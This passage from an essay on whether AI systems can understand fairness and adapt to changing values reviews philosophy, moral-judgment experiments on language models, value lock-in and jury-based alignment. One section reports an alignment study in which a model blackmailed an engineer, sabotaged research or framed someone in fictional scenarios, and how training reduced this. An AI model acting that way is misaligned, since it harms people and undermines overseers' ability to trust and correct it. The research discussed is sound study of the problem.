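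The deeper disagreement is about the definition of wisdom. Groff and Symons hold that practical wisdom is, by definition, a power that no program could reproduce. Anyone who accepts that definition has already accepted most of their conclusion. Groff and Symons acknowledge that little of their argument would persuade a utilitarian or a follower of Kant.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) treats wisdom as something researchers could build, and suggests training AI systems in wise reasoning and testing them on it. It emphasises metacognition, which means monitoring and managing one's own thinking. A care robot with this ability might realise that it knew too little about the patient's family and ask him before calling them. This proposal has not yet been demonstrated, but it shows that whether AI can understand fairness could depend partly on what such systems can do.

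### Moral authority

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that something would be missing even if a machine's advice were correct. In Sparrow's example, Adam's father is in a coma. With intensive treatment, he would probably live for another ten years in worse health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

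Sparrow thinks Adam has treated a moral decision like a mortgage calculation. Anyone can work out the interest on Adam's loan for him, but the decision about his father is his own, and so is any remorse he later feels. Other people can still advise him, and Sparrow, drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, argues that the force of their advice depends partly on the lives they have led. Someone who has had to make the same choice about a parent can say things that would sound empty from anyone else. A machine has led no such life, and Sparrow doubts that we could ever make sense of the idea that it feels remorse.

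Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with a different version of the story. This time Adam has an AI companion, Hal, that has observed him long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam can't decide, and time is running out. No one knows his father better than he does, so he turns to Hal, who knows him best, and asks which choice would fit his values and his father's. Gogoshin thinks we wouldn't criticise Adam for this, especially as he still accepts responsibility for the decision.

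Gogoshin also points out that people usually behave badly because of failings such as selfishness, weak will or inattention, and it isn't clear that machines would have these problems. A machine might also recognise that something matters morally without being able to feel remorse. But Gogoshin concedes that Hal's advice reflects Adam's values, so it doesn't show that Hal has any of its own.

A liver patient needs the ranking to be fair and needs someone to answer for it. Sparrow's example doesn't separate these needs. A program with no life story could still produce a fair ranking, just as a stranger could give Adam the right advice. Sparrow's argument is much more convincing about the need for someone to answer for the ranking, because patients can't hold a program to account. Sparrow accepts that machines can make choices with better or worse results, and concludes that their designers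 and users remain responsible for those choices.

### Learning to see people justly

*How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (Van Grunsven, 2026) examines how people's moral judgment improves. For example, the parent of an autistic child may at first misread the child's movements, then gradually learn what they express. Van Grunsven calls this kind of change moral perceptual progress and argues that law at its best encourages it. A disability rights law, for instance, can bring disabled people into workplaces where colleagues get to know them.

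A judge who meets a defendant may notice something that no legal category covers. Van Grunsven worries that AI would reduce the defendant to data and project past rulings into the future. Human judges change their minds as they get older, and new judges with different views replace them. A system trained on old decisions wouldn't change unless someone updated it. Requiring a human to sign off on each decision may not help much, because people tend to defer to machines.

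This objection is directly relevant to how ideas of fairness change. According to van de Poel and Kudina, such changes begin with situations that feel wrong. If fewer officials meet the people they make decisions about, fewer of them will feel that something is wrong.

But meeting people doesn't guarantee that a judge will see them justly. Van Grunsven cites a study that found employers won 92% of the court cases in the ten years after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect. Van Grunsven also tentatively suggests that AI could help by flagging decisions in which a judge may have misperceived someone.

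Whether AI could perceive people justly depends on a dispute about the mind. Van Grunsven holds that perception belongs to living bodies, and that things matter to them because they have needs. If minds are instead a kind of computer, there is less reason to rule out a machine that perceives people justly. The worry about courts applies either way, because even an AI that perceived people justly could leave human judges with less practice in doing so themselves.

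### European equality law

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, make a legal argument that resembles McDowell's. They find that European Union discrimination law deliberately avoids fixed tests. To decide whether a hiring policy discriminates, a court has to determine whom the policy affects, which could be everyone who saw the advertisement or only qualified applicants. It also has to decide which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, what evidence to accept and whether the employer had a good enough reason. Judges answer these questions case by case, often relying on common sense. Wachter and colleagues call this approach contextual equality and conclude that no existing fairness metric captures it.

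The choice of test can affect whether a policy counts as discriminatory. In one of their examples, a company has 100 white employees and 10 Black employees, and a policy harms all 10 Black employees. European courts have sometimes asked, in effect, whether the protected group makes up most of the people harmed. If the policy also harms 10 white employees, it passes that test, even though it harms 100% of the Black employees and 10% of the white employees. The test worked reasonably well in early cases about women, who were about half of those affected, but it gives small minorities the least protection.

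Wachter and colleagues make a limited proposal. They want courts and developers to use a common statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point. It compares people who are alike in some relevant respect, R, and a disparity exists when:

D_R > A_R

Among people who are alike in respect R, D_R is the protected group's share of those who lose out, and A_R is its share of those who benefit.

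They illustrate it with figures on graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, from a famous 1975 study:

| | Women's share of admitted applicants | Women's share of rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Six departments together | 32% | 46% |
| Average of comparisons within each department | 42% | 40% |

Within departments, women did slightly better than men on average. The first row looks like discrimination against women because they had mostly applied to departments that rejected most people. One department admitted 64% of its 933 applicants, only 108 of whom were women. Another admitted 6% of its 714 applicants, 341 of whom were women.

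The statistic doesn't determine which comparison a court should make. If women avoided some departments because those departments had made them unwelcome, comparing applicants within departments would hide part of the problem. The liver scheme raises a similar difficulty because its benefit score favours older patients over equally ill younger ones. Comparing equally ill patients would probably reveal a disparity by age, but comparing patients with the same benefit score could make it disappear, since that score determines the ranking. Wachter and colleagues therefore want the statistic to inform judges, not replace them.

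Wachter and colleagues' case against automation is strongest against fixed metrics and thresholds, which were the main tools in 2020. A language model can read a case file and discuss which groups a court should compare, so it is now less obvious that AI must ignore context. But the researchers also object that developers would lack the democratic legitimacy to set the threshold for illegal discrimination, which would remain a problem even if the software understood equality law perfectly.

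### How current models judge moral cases

Recent experiments test whether language models respond to the features of a case that matter. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts in ways meant to preserve the facts, then compared the models' verdicts:

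| Change to the post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the models judged the same post again) | 4–13% |
| Small changes in wording or structure | 7.5% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |

The models' verdicts changed about as often after small changes to a post as they did when the post stayed the same. Changing the point of view had a larger effect. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after the small changes but changed when the point of view shifted.

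Some of these reversals may be reasonable. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave things out, so a careful reader might trust a first-person account less than a neutral one. The researchers also added remarks intended to sway the verdict. Models assigned narrators more blame if they admitted to a pattern of such behaviour, which seems fair because a pattern is evidence of character. Attempts at self-justification often increased the blame as well.

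The models' behavior in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) is harder to defend. The researchers collected 60 irrelevant emotional pictures and stories and added them to the moral questions in existing tests. In some cases this shifted the models' judgments by 30% or more, even when the right answer was clear. The paper notes that people are vulnerable to such distractions too, citing research in which the smell of cinnamon rolls and background noise influenced moral judgments. Even if a model were no more easily distracted than a person, its errors could do more damage, because surgeons at different hospitals have different distractions, while one widely used model could make the same mistake everywhere.

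*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing what Graff means by moral sensitivity, because it examines which morally relevant features models identify in a case. The researchers added irrelevant material to the cases, such as extra details or an earlier chat. This significantly changed how many features each of the eight models listed, but had little effect on what the features were about. For example, a model might split "the patient's wishes" into two items without adding a new consideration.

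Together, the experiments suggest that models are more consistent in identifying what matters than in reaching a verdict. That would fit Groff and Symons's suspicion that weighing values is harder, although the comparison is rough because the experiments used different cases and methods. The results also count against the simplest version of the argument. If models had no grasp of which features matter, irrelevant material should have changed the content of their lists much more than it did.

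### What behaviour can show about understanding

Passing these tests would not be enough to show moral sensitivity, because a program that always blamed the narrator would give the same verdict however anyone reworded the post. A better test would also change something that matters. The care robot's decision about calling the patient's son should change if it is told that the son had stolen from the patient, but not if it is told the name of the son's dog.

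It would help to test with new cases, since old ones may be in a model's training data, and to ask for reasons. Graff gives reasons a lot of weight when judging whether people are competent. A chatbot may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its verdict, but testers can check by changing the case. If its stated reason for calling the family is that the patient was confused, it should act differently when he is lucid.

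A system that passed many such tests would understand fairness in one useful sense, because it could recognise what matters, apply this to new cases and respond to correction. The tests would not show that it cared about the patient or that being fair felt like anything to it. Sparrow and van Grunsven think morality involves something like this care or feeling, so behaviour alone is unlikely to change their minds.

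Passing the tests wouldn't completely answer Graff's doubt either, because the next case could always be different. This is also true of people. We trust a new surgeon partly because of a track record and partly because we expect other people to think somewhat as we do. We have less reason to expect that of AI, so we need more tests, especially of unusual cases. But that doesn't mean testing could never be enough.

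### The assumption of right answers

LaCroix and Luccioni object to moral benchmarks altogether in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025). A benchmark combines a set of test cases with a way of scoring the answers. They argue that researchers must assume moral realism to score moral answers as correct or incorrect, and usually do so without defending the assumption.

LaCroix and Luccioni are particularly critical of using moral dilemmas as test questions. In one well-known dilemma, you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person. In another, you can save them by pushing someone in front of it. A utilitarian would act in both cases, while a follower of Kant would at least refuse to push anyone. Philosophers invented these cases to bring out such disagreements, so marking one answer as correct defeats their purpose. LaCroix and Luccioni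 would prefer researchers to talk about values instead of ethics, and to specify whose values they are testing for.

This is a good objection to any claim that a model scored 90% on ethics. It is weaker against the rewording experiments, which compare a model's verdict with its own earlier verdict and need no answer key. Researchers must still assume that certain changes are morally irrelevant, but people with very different moral theories can agree that a picture unrelated to the case shouldn't affect the verdict. Researchers can also measure how well a model predicts the judgments of a particular group, such as liver patients, without claiming that the group is right.

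A high score on that last test would show that the model could identify what those patients thought was fair. Sparrow warns against confusing this with knowing what is fair, since majorities once accepted slavery.

### Tasks that need less moral sensitivity

Graff concedes that an AI system might do well in a restricted area if people could list nearly all the features that might matter there and state how each one counts, without exceptions. This is more likely when officials act for the public than when friends or relatives decide, because officials are supposed to ignore personal relationships. Graff's example is triage after a disaster, when there isn't enough equipment or medicine for everyone. Most countries already use checklists or decision trees for this, partly so that a patient's chances don't depend on one doctor's moral intuitions.

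The concession covers systems that follow rules or combine rules with learning, but Graff remains doubtful about those that learn entirely from examples. Public tasks can also require discretion. Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most had made innocent administrative mistakes. Some journalists and members of parliament concluded that officials had relied too much on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to consider individual cases.

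Graff thinks there can be other reasons to prefer AI even where discretion matters. Self-driving cars, for example, might sometimes make moral mistakes that a good driver would avoid, but still be worth having if they prevented many deaths.

Liver allocation falls between triage and the benefit cases. A formula can compare thousands of patients on the same terms, and few people would want a surgeon's friendship with a patient to affect the ranking. But it took people to notice that the British scheme's five-year limit might be unfair to younger patients. The program doesn't need moral sensitivity for routine rankings as long as someone who has it regularly examines the results, hears appeals and can change the formula.

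## Whether AI systems can keep up with changing values

A hospital's ranking program can stay fair only if someone notices when its formula has become unfair and then changes it. But surgeons see the program's rankings every day and may gradually accept the idea of fairness behind them. The program could then prevent a change in values instead of just falling behind it.

### A dilemma about machines and moral progress

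Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that designers can't avoid this problem by choosing better values. Their paper is about "moral machines", which use some representation of moral values to act or give advice. A self-driving car is a moral machine if it has to choose between hitting three adults and hitting two children, and so would be a program that ranks patients for a liver transplant. A fire alarm is not, even though it saves lives, because it doesn't use a representation of moral values.

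Kenward and Sinclair think that if designers encode the values most people hold today, their machines will help keep those values in place. Designers who encode more progressive values instead impose their own moral views on everyone else, and people may reject the machines anyway.

The argument depends on some idea of what moral progress is, but anyone who had a complete account of it could program that into the machine. Kenward and Sinclair therefore use a minimal test, under which a change in values is progress if it makes catastrophic suffering much less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Other changes may be progress too. Their main example is the environment. Most Europeans claim to care about it as much as about other people, yet they do far too little to protect it, and a machine that copied their behaviour would copy that failure. A hospital couldn't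 use the test to decide whether to favour a patient of 30 or one of 65.

### Whether machines would slow moral progress

Kenward and Sinclair expect designers to encode the consensus because doing so helps sell their systems. People trust systems that make the decisions they expect, and they prefer moral judgments that match their own. Principles with very wide support, such as human rights, are too general to determine who should get scarce medical treatment, so designers need another source of guidance, and their users' opinions are the obvious one.

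Chatbot developers have not simply copied majority opinion, although that was a reasonable prediction in 2021. *Claude's Constitution* describes the values Anthropic intends its chatbot, Claude, to have. But Anthropic has to sell Claude, so it has a reason not to stray too far from what its customers will accept.

The next step in the argument is that people will rely on these machines. Kenward and Sinclair point out that even some non-religious Jews ask rabbis to decide medical dilemmas for them, and that pilots have crashed after relying too heavily on autopilots. The autopilot example is about losing a skill, which isn't quite the same as losing the habit of questioning a value. Their comparison with English employment law fits better. The legal scholar Simon Deakin found "frozen accidents" in that law, rules that suited masters and servants but still apply to modern employers and employees.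 They last because newer rules build on them and because people tend to justify whatever already exists. A ranking formula could last in the same way if a hospital's reports, appeals and staff training all came to depend on it.

Kenward and Sinclair suspect that consulting a supposedly ethical machine could also give people an excuse to do more damage elsewhere, just as buying one "green" product can make them feel entitled to.

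They argue that such machines would impede progress because people will sometimes follow a machine when they might otherwise have followed a reformer. Some progress would be lost this way, but there might not be less of it overall, because people could also follow the machine instead of someone with worse views. Suppose a chatbot gives everyone the majority's opinion about whether immigrants should have equal access to transplants. Someone who would have picked up a prejudice from an uncle now hears something better, while someone who would have met a campaigner hears something worse.

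Kenward and Sinclair could reply that these effects don't cancel out. Reforms usually begin with a minority who win over the majority through argument, example and sometimes self-sacrifice. The harm from losing a few early supporters might therefore outweigh the good from improving the views of many latecomers. This is plausible, but nobody has measured either effect. Kenward and Sinclair acknowledge that few machines were making moral decisions when they wrote, so they had little direct evidence and didn't try to estimate the size of the risk.

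Software can also spread a reform quickly once an institution has agreed to it. When the American transplant network banned race-based kidney formulas in July 2022, the ban applied to every hospital on the same day, so reformers didn't have to persuade each kidney doctor separately.

### Whether people would reject progressive machines

One of Kenward and Sinclair's two objections to encoding progressive values is about legitimacy. Designers who follow prevailing norms can claim a sort of democratic support for their choice, but those who pick one of many possible progressive moralities are relying on their own outlook.

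Designers could answer this dilemma by letting the public choose, as researchers did with the public's constitution for a chatbot. People often endorse higher standards than they live by. Kenward and Sinclair themselves think that people's stated values tend to be more progressive than the ones that drive their behaviour. Suppose a hospital's stakeholders vote for equal treatment of immigrants but tend to rank immigrants lower when choosing quickly between patients. A program that followed the vote would treat immigrants more equally than the stakeholders do, and would have their authorization. This solution works only where people's stated values are better than their conduct, so it can't help with a value that almost nobody holds yet.

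The other objection is that people would react badly. Psychologists have found that people tend to disparage those who seem morally superior, especially if they want to ignore the person's advice, think the person is claiming the moral high ground, or see the person as a hypocrite. A progressive machine could easily provoke all of these reactions, because it might recommend sacrifices, its designers would have made it to be morally better than its users, and it wouldn't have to follow its own advice. People also discount the opinions of groups they don't belong to, and Kenward and Sinclair call non-human agents "in some sense the ultimate outgroup". Finally, people sometimes become more convinced of their own view after hearing the other side.

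They inferred all this from how people treat one another, and they knew of no study that had tested it on moral machines. The closest case they mention is the 2020 British protest against an algorithm that set school exam grades, but those pupils were angry about their grades, and the algorithm wasn't meant to make anyone behave more morally. People might even take criticism more easily from software than from a colleague, whom they may resent for seeming smug. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants preferred the AI's group statements to those of human mediators slightly more often than not. But those statements were meant to express what the participants already thought, so they don't show how people would respond to an AI that disagreed with them.

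The argument is also in tension with itself, because it depends on people both relying on machines for moral guidance and dismissing them. Both could be true if people accept advice that suits them and reject the rest. But then a conventional machine would change few minds, and would do harm mainly by reassuring people that they needn't change.

Much of the software that affects people gives no moral advice. A surgeon, for example, sees a list of patients without any argument about what society owes the young. She has little reason to feel judged by the list, so a new formula for producing it, whether better or worse, would probably meet less resistance than a chatbot that moralizes.

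### How values become locked in

Value lock-in is the entrenchment of one period's or one group's values. Freedman illustrates it with the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, an early meeting of AI researchers. If the researchers had built AI with the values of their time, and people had used it as widely as they now use chatbots, those values would still constrain our lives, even though we would consider them repressive.

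Outdated values can remain in an AI system even if nobody defends them. Collecting new preferences and retraining a large model are expensive, so Freedman expects developers to postpone the work or skip it. The long wait for agreed changes to the British liver scheme shows that delay can have causes other than money.

Lock-in becomes more likely if a system also influences the people whose values it should follow. Suppose, for example, that surgeons and the program start with the same view. Left to themselves, the surgeons would become one point more favourable to younger patients each year, but seeing the program's rankings pulls them back each year by a fifth of the gap between their view and the one built into the program.

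| | How far the surgeons have moved after ten years |
|---|---|
| No program | 10 points |
| Program retrained every year on their latest views | 8 points |
| Program never retrained | 3.6 points |

If the hospital never retrains the program, the surgeons will never move more than four points. At that distance, the program pulls them back each year by as much as they would otherwise move. Yearly retraining slows the change but doesn't stop it.

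The real pull might be much weaker than a fifth, or stronger. The one point a year that drives the change in this example has to come from surgeons who notice something wrong, or from patients who tell them about it, rather than from retraining.

### Revising a model's principles

The least ambitious way to keep an AI system up to date is for people to revise it. With a scoring formula, someone can change the weight for age and see exactly how the ranking changes. A language model has no such number to edit, so its developers have to write down the new principle, train the model on it, and check whether its behaviour changes.

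Anthropic treats its constitution for Claude as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and uses it in training. But it warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". If Anthropic revised the constitution, it would still have to train Claude on the new version, and Claude's behaviour might not fully match it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated how far such training carries over to new situations. They tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional scenarios where it had a goal and could pursue it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of extra training:

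| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explained the ethical reasons | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this training with reasons | 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The most surprising result came from training on conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. They worked as well as training that closely resembled the test and used 28 times as much text, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

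Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one set of experiments, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that developers who revise a principle should teach the reasons for it as well as examples of it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for this by training models on documents discussing a set of principles before the usual training on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could still adopt different values, depending on which principles they had learned about first.

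This partly answers Graff's worry that any set of examples fits more than one pattern. A hospital's past rankings of patients might fit both "save the most years of life" and "give everyone a chance to grow old". A document explaining which one the hospital meant could influence how a model ranks patients unlike any in the examples.

Still, Kutasov and colleagues didn't test a revised idea of fairness. Nearly everyone who wrote the books and websites Claude was trained on already condemned blackmail, so the extra training strengthened a view that was common in that material. A new conception of fairness would contradict much of it. The researchers also noticed that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. A model might similarly describe a hospital's new principle accurately without applying it.

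Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about how far training carries over, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over well to particular tests, but also found that training directly on cases like the test did little to improve the model's behaviour elsewhere.

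Checking the result may also become harder. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading what they do write. A hospital that had revised its principles would need to test the model on many kinds of task, such as answering a patient's question, sorting a spreadsheet and reviewing an appeal. The revision would have failed in its most important use if the model gave weight to youth in conversation but not when sorting the spreadsheet.

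### Following change with a renewable jury

Some researchers want systems that adjust more continuously. In *Dynamic Fairness*, Stillwell (2026) proposes treating fairness as "an ongoing process of moral adaptation" and illustrates the idea with synthetic examples. Tzeng and Dignum argue that AI should reason about values over the long term so that it could, for instance, give sustainability more weight as people come to care more about it.

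Tzeng and Dignum also describe a case where this could go wrong. A manager tells an employee who values honesty to withhold some information from a client until a negotiation is over. The employee complies but still values honesty. An assistant that updated on her behaviour that week would wrongly infer that she valued it less.

Freedman's method, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, avoids learning from such everyday compromises by asking new groups of people to compare answers at intervals. It is a form of jury learning with four steps:

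1. Developers use comparisons from many people to learn a few shared scoring components and each person's weights on them.
2. A jury of these personal models votes on the AI's draft answers.
3. Some time later, a new group of people answers a small selection of the original questions. The developers keep the components as they are and estimate only the new people's weights.
4. The new people's models join the pool of jurors. In one version, models older than a set age leave it.

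A person's score for an answer is a weighted sum:

score = (weight 1 × component 1) + (weight 2 × component 2) + … + (weight K × component K)

Suppose policies are scored on two components, urgency and years of life gained. A policy that puts the sickest first scores 2 on urgency and 1 on years gained, and a policy that saves the most life-years scores 1 and 2. A juror who weights urgency at 0.8 and years gained at 0.4 gives the policies 2.0 and 1.6, so she prefers to put the sickest first. If a later juror has the opposite weights, the scores are reversed. The developers can add her to the jury without retraining the language model or relearning the components. Updating therefore takes much less work, so developers have one less reason to leave old values in place.

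### How far a jury can fall behind

Freedman proves a limit on how badly such a jury can misrepresent the current population. Doubling all of a person's weights wouldn't change how she ranks the answers, so Freedman represents each person by the direction of her weights alone. Two people with the same direction are a distance of 0 apart, and two with opposite directions are a distance of 2 apart. The distance between a jury and the population is the average distance its members would have to move to match the population. The limit is:

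distance from the current population ≤ estimation + sampling + staleness

Estimation error comes from measuring each juror's weights with a short questionnaire. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of jurors to represent everyone. Staleness comes from jurors who joined before values changed.

Suppose the pool keeps jurors from the last w periods, and the population's values move by at most d in each period. The newest jurors are up to date, those from one period ago are out of date by at most d, those from two periods ago by at most 2d, and so on up to (w − 1)d. The average of these is:

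staleness ≤ (w − 1)d/2

With a drift of 0.02 per period, staleness is at most 0.04 for a window of 5 periods and at most 0.2 for a window of 21. If everyone's values had moved by the same amount in the same way, these limits would be turns of about 2 and 11 degrees.

A short window includes fewer jurors, so it isn't always better. With 30 new jurors each period, a window of 5 has 150 jurors and a window of 21 has 630. But at the rate Freedman expects for six components, roughly quadrupling the number of jurors would reduce the limit on sampling error by only about a quarter. If values are changing quickly, that reduction may not make up for using more out-of-date data.

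The calculation depends on knowing how fast values can change, and they don't always change steadily. The race term stayed in American kidney formulas for two decades, and then a task force replaced it in just over a year. If everyone changed their minds at once, jurors with the new view would have a majority in the third period under a window of 5, but not until the eleventh under a window of 21.

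### Juries from three centuries

No one can recruit jurors from the future, so Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the past. Each person weighted six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman chose typical weights for each century by hand. For example, 75% of the simulated 16th-century people gave high weight to authority and purity and negative weight to equality, while 70% of those from the 21st century did roughly the opposite.

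The personal models learned these people's preferences fairly well. They put pairs of answers in the right order 91% of the time for the 16th century, 86% for the 20th and 90% for the 21st. Freedman then drew 200 random juries of 30 for each century, and 200 more with equal numbers from all three centuries. They voted on numbered answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. These answers won most often:

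| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 by instant runoff, 8 by Borda count |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 by instant runoff, 1 by Borda count | 4 by instant runoff, 6 by Borda count |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 by instant runoff, 4 by Borda count | 3 |

Replacing the jurors usually changed the answer, as the method intends. None of the mixed juries' usual winners was the 21st century's choice, which suggests a risk in keeping old jurors for too long. On gender equality and marriage, instant runoff usually elected the 16th century's favourite, while the Borda count usually elected the 20th century's. A real pool of jurors would rarely contain such extreme differences, but the voting rule could still determine how much influence its oldest members had.

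The test shows that the method can work when people's values have the structure it assumes, but not how real people from those centuries would have voted. Freedman plans to use historical polls and surveys in future. A present-day version of Claude also wrote all the candidate answers, so the simulated 16th-century jurors could choose only from a modern model's guesses about what people of their time might say.

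### What fixed components can miss

A bigger problem is that new jurors can change the weights but not the components. Suppose the only components for a liver ranking are urgency and years gained, and the program counts years gained only up to five. Two patients are equally urgent, and each would gain five years by that measure. One is 25 and the other is 65. With weights a and b, their scores are:

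25-year-old: (a × urgency) + (b × 5)

65-year-old: (a × urgency) + (b × 5)

The scores are the same for any a and b. If society came to believe that everyone deserves a chance to grow old, the hospital would still never give the younger patient priority, even if it replaced every juror, because the new jurors would be voting with models that couldn't represent that belief.

The update might even seem to have worked. If the younger patients in the questionnaire tended to gain more years, people who favoured the young would appear to put a lot of weight on years gained. The program would then apply that weight to older patients too, which isn't what those people meant.

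Freedman's limit on error doesn't cover this, because it measures people's values only as far as the existing components can represent them. The simulation couldn't reveal the problem either, since Freedman built the simulated people's values from the same six concerns that the models used. Because new participants answer a selection of the old questions, a consideration nobody thought of at the start may never come up.

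Components learned from large numbers of comparisons might capture part of a new consideration by accident. Developers can also learn new components, but that means repeating work the method was supposed to save. A safeguard that takes less work would be to ask new participants what the questions left out and check whether the models are making more mistakes than before. Frequent mistakes about young patients, for example, would suggest that something was missing.

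Even with the right components, a jury follows every change in values, good or bad. Freedman describes the method as "agnostic to the direction of time", which is why it could be tested on the past. If the public became more prejudiced against immigrants, new jurors would gradually bring that prejudice into the decisions.

Developers could admit only jurors whose views had changed legitimately, for example through informed reflection and without manipulation. They would then have to judge which changes were legitimate, which would again raise Kenward and Sinclair's question about the designers' authority. Freedman warns that decisions about jurors, questions and voting rules all affect whose values count, and that a process could look democratic but produce an unrepresentative result.

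### Anticipating moral progress

A system that adapts only after people's values change will always lag behind them. If a hospital's program had predicted that people would later reject the race term, some Black patients might have received kidneys years earlier. According to Freedman, *ProgressGym* (2024), a project subtitled "Alignment with a millennium of moral progress", tries to model how moral change happens and predict how it will continue, an approach called "progress alignment". Freedman considers it simpler and more practical to adapt after a change has happened.

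It is easy to extend a trend but hard to know whether the trend is good. Freedman's simulated people can illustrate this, although their values are invented. The table gives the average weight on three of the six concerns in each century, and what the weight would be in the 22nd century if the latest change simply repeated itself:

| Concern | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | 22nd century, if the change repeats |
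|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | −0.83 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.38 |
| Authority | 1.05 | 0.40 | −0.07 | −0.54 |
| Proportionality | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

On this forecast, people in the next century would care a great deal about equality and hardly at all about rewarding merit. Some people today would call that progress and others would call it a loss. The forecast doesn't show which view is right or why the weights changed. People might have been persuaded by good arguments or given in to pressure.

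Trends can also reverse. American law moved towards recognising disparate impact in 1971 and again in 1991, but a system that extended this trend would not have predicted the federal retreat of 2025. We can't tell from the failed prediction whether the system had been wrong about fairness all along, as supporters of the retreat would say, or the government had taken a step backwards, as opponents would say.

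Researchers could instead train a system on changes that almost everyone now considers progress, such as the abolition of slavery. The system might learn something useful, such as the kinds of argument that reformers made. But because people today would have chosen the examples, it could instead learn that progress means moving closer to present-day values. A system trained this way in 1900 would have learned to favor the values of 1900. The method would be least reliable where current opinion is wrong, which is where people would most need it. Kenward and Sinclair's minimal test depends less on current opinion, but it applies only to changes that make catastrophes less likely.

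Acting on predictions about future values risks making them self-fulfilling. If a popular chatbot promoted the values it predicted people would hold in twenty years, people might adopt those values because of the chatbot. The prediction's accuracy would then be no evidence that people had discovered anything.

An AI could help by looking for signs that an existing rule is hard to justify, without predicting what people will believe. For the British liver score, a program could report the gap between younger patients and equally ill older ones, trace most of it to the five-year limit, and estimate how a ten-year limit would change the ranking. Patients and surgeons could check every step of this analysis.

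This approach would propose a change but leave the decision to people, so it would largely avoid the objection about legitimacy. It also fits Kenward and Sinclair's own suggestion that automatic systems can support human decisions without computing moral values. Surgeons might still resent the criticism. To test this, researchers could give two groups of surgeons the same analysis, tell one group that a colleague wrote it and the other that an AI did, and compare how many in each group want to reconsider the formula.

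## Value sensitive design as a reply

A program can report that a ranking works against young patients, but the report changes nothing unless someone reads it and has the authority to act. Supporters of value sensitive design can therefore answer the claim that AI can't keep up with changing ideas of fairness by looking beyond the AI:

1. What has to adapt is the whole arrangement that produces decisions. It includes the software, the people who use and oversee it, and the rules they follow.
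2. Designers can build this arrangement so that people regularly examine its values and revise them.
3. So the arrangement can adapt even if the model can't understand fairness or notice that ideas of it have changed.

The first step reflects a common view of technology. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel (2023) describes AI systems as combinations of technologies, people, social rules, artificial agents and the technical rules that govern those agents. On this view, the hospital's ranking program is one part of a system that also includes the surgeons, the oversight committee and the appeals panel.

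The American kidney formula supports the reply. The formula understands nothing, but the transplant network banned its race term once enough people thought the term was unfair. The term had lasted for two decades, however, so an arrangement that can adapt may still adapt very slowly.

### What the reply concedes

Someone who thinks AI can't understand fairness could object that this changes the question from whether AI can adapt to whether the arrangement it is part of can. A printed rulebook is also part of an arrangement that adapts, but nobody would say the rulebook itself adapts.

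The objection is correct about the model. The reply doesn't show that an AI system understands fairness or could notice by itself when ideas of fairness change. But people often use the claim about AI to argue that institutions relying on it will be stuck with old ideas of fairness. The reply shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the model's limits alone.

One of the two remaining disagreements is about whether AI should do some of the moral reasoning itself. Van de Poel opposes this, partly because researchers are far from creating artificial moral intelligence. That reason is weaker than it was in 2023, since chatbots can now discuss moral cases in detail. Van de Poel also argues that building more complex systems to control our surroundings often causes more unintended consequences. For example, if the hospital used a second AI to keep the first one fair, someone would have to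 check the second one too.

The other disagreement is about whether people will actually do the examining and revising. The surgeons who got used to the program's rankings could attend every review and approve the formula each time, because the program had influenced their idea of fairness. The second step of the reply needs reviewers who can still see the program's faults, and scheduling reviews doesn't guarantee that.

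### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman and colleagues divide the work of value sensitive design into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat as they learn more.

In a conceptual investigation, the hospital's designers would identify the stakeholders, define the values at stake and look for likely conflicts. People can belong to more than one stakeholder group. In a project that simulated urban growth, some planners used the simulation at work and also lived in the area it covered. Similarly, a surgeon could have a sister on the waiting list.

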